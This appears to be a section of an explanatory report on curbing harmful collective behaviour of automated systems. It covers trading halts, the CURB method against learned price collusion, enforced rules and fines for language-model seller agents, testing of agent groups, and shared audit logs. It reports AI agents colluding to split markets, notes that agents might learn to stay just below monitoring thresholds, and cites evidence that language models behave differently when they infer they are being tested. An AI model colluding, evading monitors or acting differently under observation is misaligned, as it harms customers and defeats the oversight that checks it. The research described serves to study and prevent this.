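A random delay helps when machines only need to avoid acting at the same time. When their reactions to one another escalate, as those of trading programs did in the crash of 2010, somebody may have to interrupt them.

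A trading halt stops purchases and sales once the price has moved by a set amount. This interrupts the loop in which each sale lowers the price and each lower price sets off more sales. It also gives people time to find out whether any news explains the fall. Traders can usually still place and cancel orders during the halt. The exchange then reopens with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

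In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped the market on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without a halt.

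Trading halts worked much less well in China in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after shares fell 5% and for the rest of the day after they fell 7%. On 7 January shares reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

When a price approaches the limit at which trading halts, people who have to sell that day hurry to do so before the halt, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a mathematical model to show that halts can increase price swings in this way. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied pauses in single shares on the Nasdaq exchange. They found that the pauses helped traders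 arrive at a new price, but that prices swung more afterwards and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

The length of the halt probably matters a lot. Hardly anyone would rush to avoid a five-second pause like the one just before the 2010 recovery, but being locked in until the next day is a serious risk. However, five seconds is too short for a person to read the news, so such a pause helps only if programs or their settings respond to it.

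Limiting how often a machine may act is a milder version of the same idea. A cap of one request a minute would have kept Anthropic's agents from flooding their shared job system. An operator could get round the cap by starting more agents, unless the system can tell who owns them. Both kinds of limit also require a central point that all the machines must go through, such as the exchange in share trading, and home chargers have no such point.

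### Removing the threat of retaliation

Stopping a shop's pricing program would do little about a price that has been too high for months. One alternative is to change what the program learns. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* presents a method for this called CURB, which penalises a program for treating its rival differently after a price cut.

To measure the difference, CURB compares how often the program charges each price in the two situations. It adds up the gaps and halves the total. Suppose a program charges the high price 90% of the time if its rival has kept its price up, but only 20% of the time after a cut. With two possible prices, the difference is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. The program then learns from this reward instead of from its profit alone:

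reward = profit − λ × difference

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 0.5, the program in the example loses 0.35 in every round.

The penalty alone is not enough, because two programs that ignore each other could both stay at the high price. CURB therefore also feeds each program made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

The researchers tested this on Q-learning programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Their collusion index measures profit on the same scale as the profit gain, from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly:

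| Two sellers | Collusion index |
| --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.88 |
| Platform favours the cheaper seller | 0.07 |
| Platform also takes past prices into account | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 0.002 |

A penalty of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three sellers, 0.2 was only partly effective, but 0.5 again brought the index close to zero. The method also worked on programs that use neural networks and in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The comparison with the platform rules is less fair than it looks because the researchers trained programs under those rules but tested them without the rules, while a real platform would keep the rules in place.

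These results don't settle whether retaliation caused the high prices. The researchers assumed that it did, but the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calls this into question. When the researchers tested the two halves of CURB separately, the penalty reduced collusion only partly and the made-up experiences hardly at all. The combination may work because it also teaches the programs that undercutting is profitable, which they had failed to discover.

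A real shop would find it hard to supply those experiences, because the researchers calculated the profit from each imaginary price cut with the simulated market's demand formula, which no shopkeeper has. The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, since a shop that matches a rival's sale is also reacting to a price cut.

The larger obstacle is that sellers have no reason to install CURB, because in the simulation it removes nearly all the extra profit from collusion. An authority would have to require it and then check that sellers were using the approved program.

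### Published rules and fines

Instead of changing the programs, an authority can make collusion expensive. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on language-model agents in *Institutional AI*. Two sellers each chose how much of two products to make, and the price of a product fell as the total quantity rose. Earlier agents had divided this kind of market between them, each taking over one product.

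The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, sellers had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it, but the ban was not enforced. In the third, sellers traded under published rules, and a program enforced them by checking the public record of quantities, prices and market shares for signs of collusion. The penalty was a warning for a first offence, then a fine, and finally suspension. A seller that changed its behaviour could return to good standing.

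Enforcement cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% (45 runs) to 5.6% (5 runs). The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The sellers ran on small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, half in pairs of the same model and half in mixed pairs.

The reasoning behind the fines is simple. A seller that cares only about profit will stop colluding if:

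chance of being caught × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion earns an extra 100 a round and the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must be at least 400 to cancel out the gain. If sellers find a subtler method and the chance falls to one in ten, the minimum rises to 1,000.

The scale measures how the sellers divided the market, not what buyers paid. In the original experiment by Lin and colleagues, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe it, a product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity. One seller could make the product for 40 and the other for 50. If they competed, they would make about 47 and 27 units, for a price of about 63. The agents often settled at around 80 and 5 units. A split this lopsided would count as severe collusion, yet the price would be only 57.50 because the total quantity is higher. So the fall from 50% to 5.6%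 is good evidence that enforcement stopped sellers from dividing up the market, but weaker evidence that it helped their customers.

The experiment also changed several things at once. Sellers under enforcement received a notice every round about their status, the penalties and how to recover, so these reminders may explain part of the effect. Because the rules were public, a more capable agent might learn to stay just below the level that triggers a warning.

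Outside a simulation, the enforcer must be able to see every seller's figures and collect fines. An online marketplace could do that for the shops it hosts, but no comparable body watches two shops with separate websites. The enforcing program would also have to distinguish sellers that collude from sellers that specialise because each is better at making one product.

### Testing mixed groups before release

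Halts and fines take effect once the machines are in use, but testing machines together could reveal a problem earlier. There are two main ways to do this. In a joint simulation, each maker supplies its program, or a sealed copy that others can run but not read, and the tester runs them all in one simulated street or market. In an interoperability trial, makers bring real devices together and check that they process one another's messages correctly, as the makers in the European truck project did.

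Machines that each pass a test alone may still fail together, because a test of one machine has to assume something about the others. The language models that pulled over to the right or to the left for an emergency vehicle would each have passed a test among cars that followed the same convention. A test of one charger can likewise miss a fault in its random delay. If a maker's chargers all generate their "random" numbers from the same starting value, the delays of any one charger would look random to an inspector. But after a power cut, every charger of that model could wait exactly 417 seconds and then start together.

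Testing in pairs isn't enough either. In the ring of three networks whose routes never settle, any two reach stable routes once the third is removed, so an engineer who tested all three pairs would approve all three networks.

As the number of models grows, there are soon too many combinations to test them all. BEIS estimated in 2021 that between 900 and 1,100 models of private charger were on sale in Britain. A thousand models form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Testing the pairs alone would take almost a year at one a minute. A tester could concentrate on the common combinations. Three manufacturers accounted for about 70% of the home chargers installed under a government grant scheme in 2020, so testing their chargers together would cover much of what is installed. It would miss a rare model that causes trouble, as a single GPT seller did in mixed markets by keeping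 prices from settling.

A group of machines that passes a test may also behave differently later. Q-learning programs from different training runs compete when they first meet but can return to high prices as they keep learning, so a short test before release might miss the problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. Updating any one product also changes the group that was tested.

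Methods for testing groups of agents are still immature. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, an earlier report by Reid and colleagues recommends testing such groups in stages, with simulations, observation, benchmarks and deliberate attacks. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues still list evaluating several agents together among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

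### Shared records and identity

When testing misses a problem, an investigator has to reconstruct it afterwards. For two pricing programs, a useful shared record would contain the time of each price change, the program that made it, the program's version and owner, and the rival price it had last read. An investigator could then see whether one shop's price followed the other's, which would point to mutual adjustment, or whether both followed the same wholesale price, which would point to correlated behaviour.

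The two companies' clocks have to agree. If they differ by a second and each program reacts within a tenth of a second, the follower can appear in the record to have moved first.

In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the enforcing program could add entries to its log but could not change old ones. Each entry linked a penalty to the evidence and the rule behind it. The log also included a digest of the rules, a short code calculated from their full text. Changing any word of the rules changes the code, so an auditor can use it to check which version was in force.

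Rival companies could use digests without showing each other their data. Each would keep its own log and regularly deposit a digest of it with a third party. If a company later edited its log, an investigator who asked for it would find that it no longer matched the digest. This would reveal edits, but not entries that were false when the program recorded them.

A record is of little use if the investigator can't tell whose machine it describes. Penalties also depend on identity. If a suspended agent can return under a new name by paying for a new account, the suspension costs roughly the price of that account and no longer deters collusion. A lasting identifier would have to identify the owner as well as the agent, since one person may run dozens of agents.

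Physical products are only slightly easier to trace. The UK government's draft would make manufacturers and importers record the model, variant and number of units of each smart appliance they put on the market, and keep this register for ten years. An engineer investigating a new peak could find out how many chargers of one model were on sale, but not which houses have them or when they started.

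Nobody has seriously tested these ideas among independent companies. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, one research team ran both sellers, the rules and the log, so it never had to combine records from companies that distrusted each other or deal with an agent that changed its name. Reid and colleagues name standards for agent identity as another gap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that privacy law may also prevent companies from pooling complete logs, which would make collusion between agents of different organisations harder to control.

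### Matching the measure to the cause

A measure that works against one kind of joint outcome can be useless or harmful against another.

| Cause | Measure that fits | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines act at the same moment | random delay | the total load, which needs scheduling |
| Sellers keep prices high | market rules with monitoring and penalties | collusion that the monitor can't recognise |
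| Machines follow incompatible conventions | an agreed protocol | machines that don't use it |

Random delays suit chargers, as they suited the routers at Berkeley, because neither gains anything from acting at the same moment as the others. An owner's only reason to defeat the delay is impatience, whereas two shops that profit from a high price also have a financial reason. A random wait before each price change would also leave a rival's price visible, and in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, seeing that price was enough for Q-learners with a memory to keep colluding.

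Preventing miscoordination requires a protocol for cases where both sides make the same choice. Aircraft collision-avoidance units, for example, use their identification numbers to resolve such conflicts. Manufacturers have a reason to adopt this kind of protocol because they all want the outcome it produces. But a protocol through which rival shops announced their next prices would give them the information they need to collude.

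Fines are a poor way to reduce the charging peak, because each owner adds at most a few kilowatts to it. Changing the tariff or the software that schedules the cars addresses the cause more directly.

A halt is useful when nobody yet knows the cause, because it stops a fast process whatever is driving it. But the machines restart with the same rules, so the operators need to find out during the halt which rules to change.
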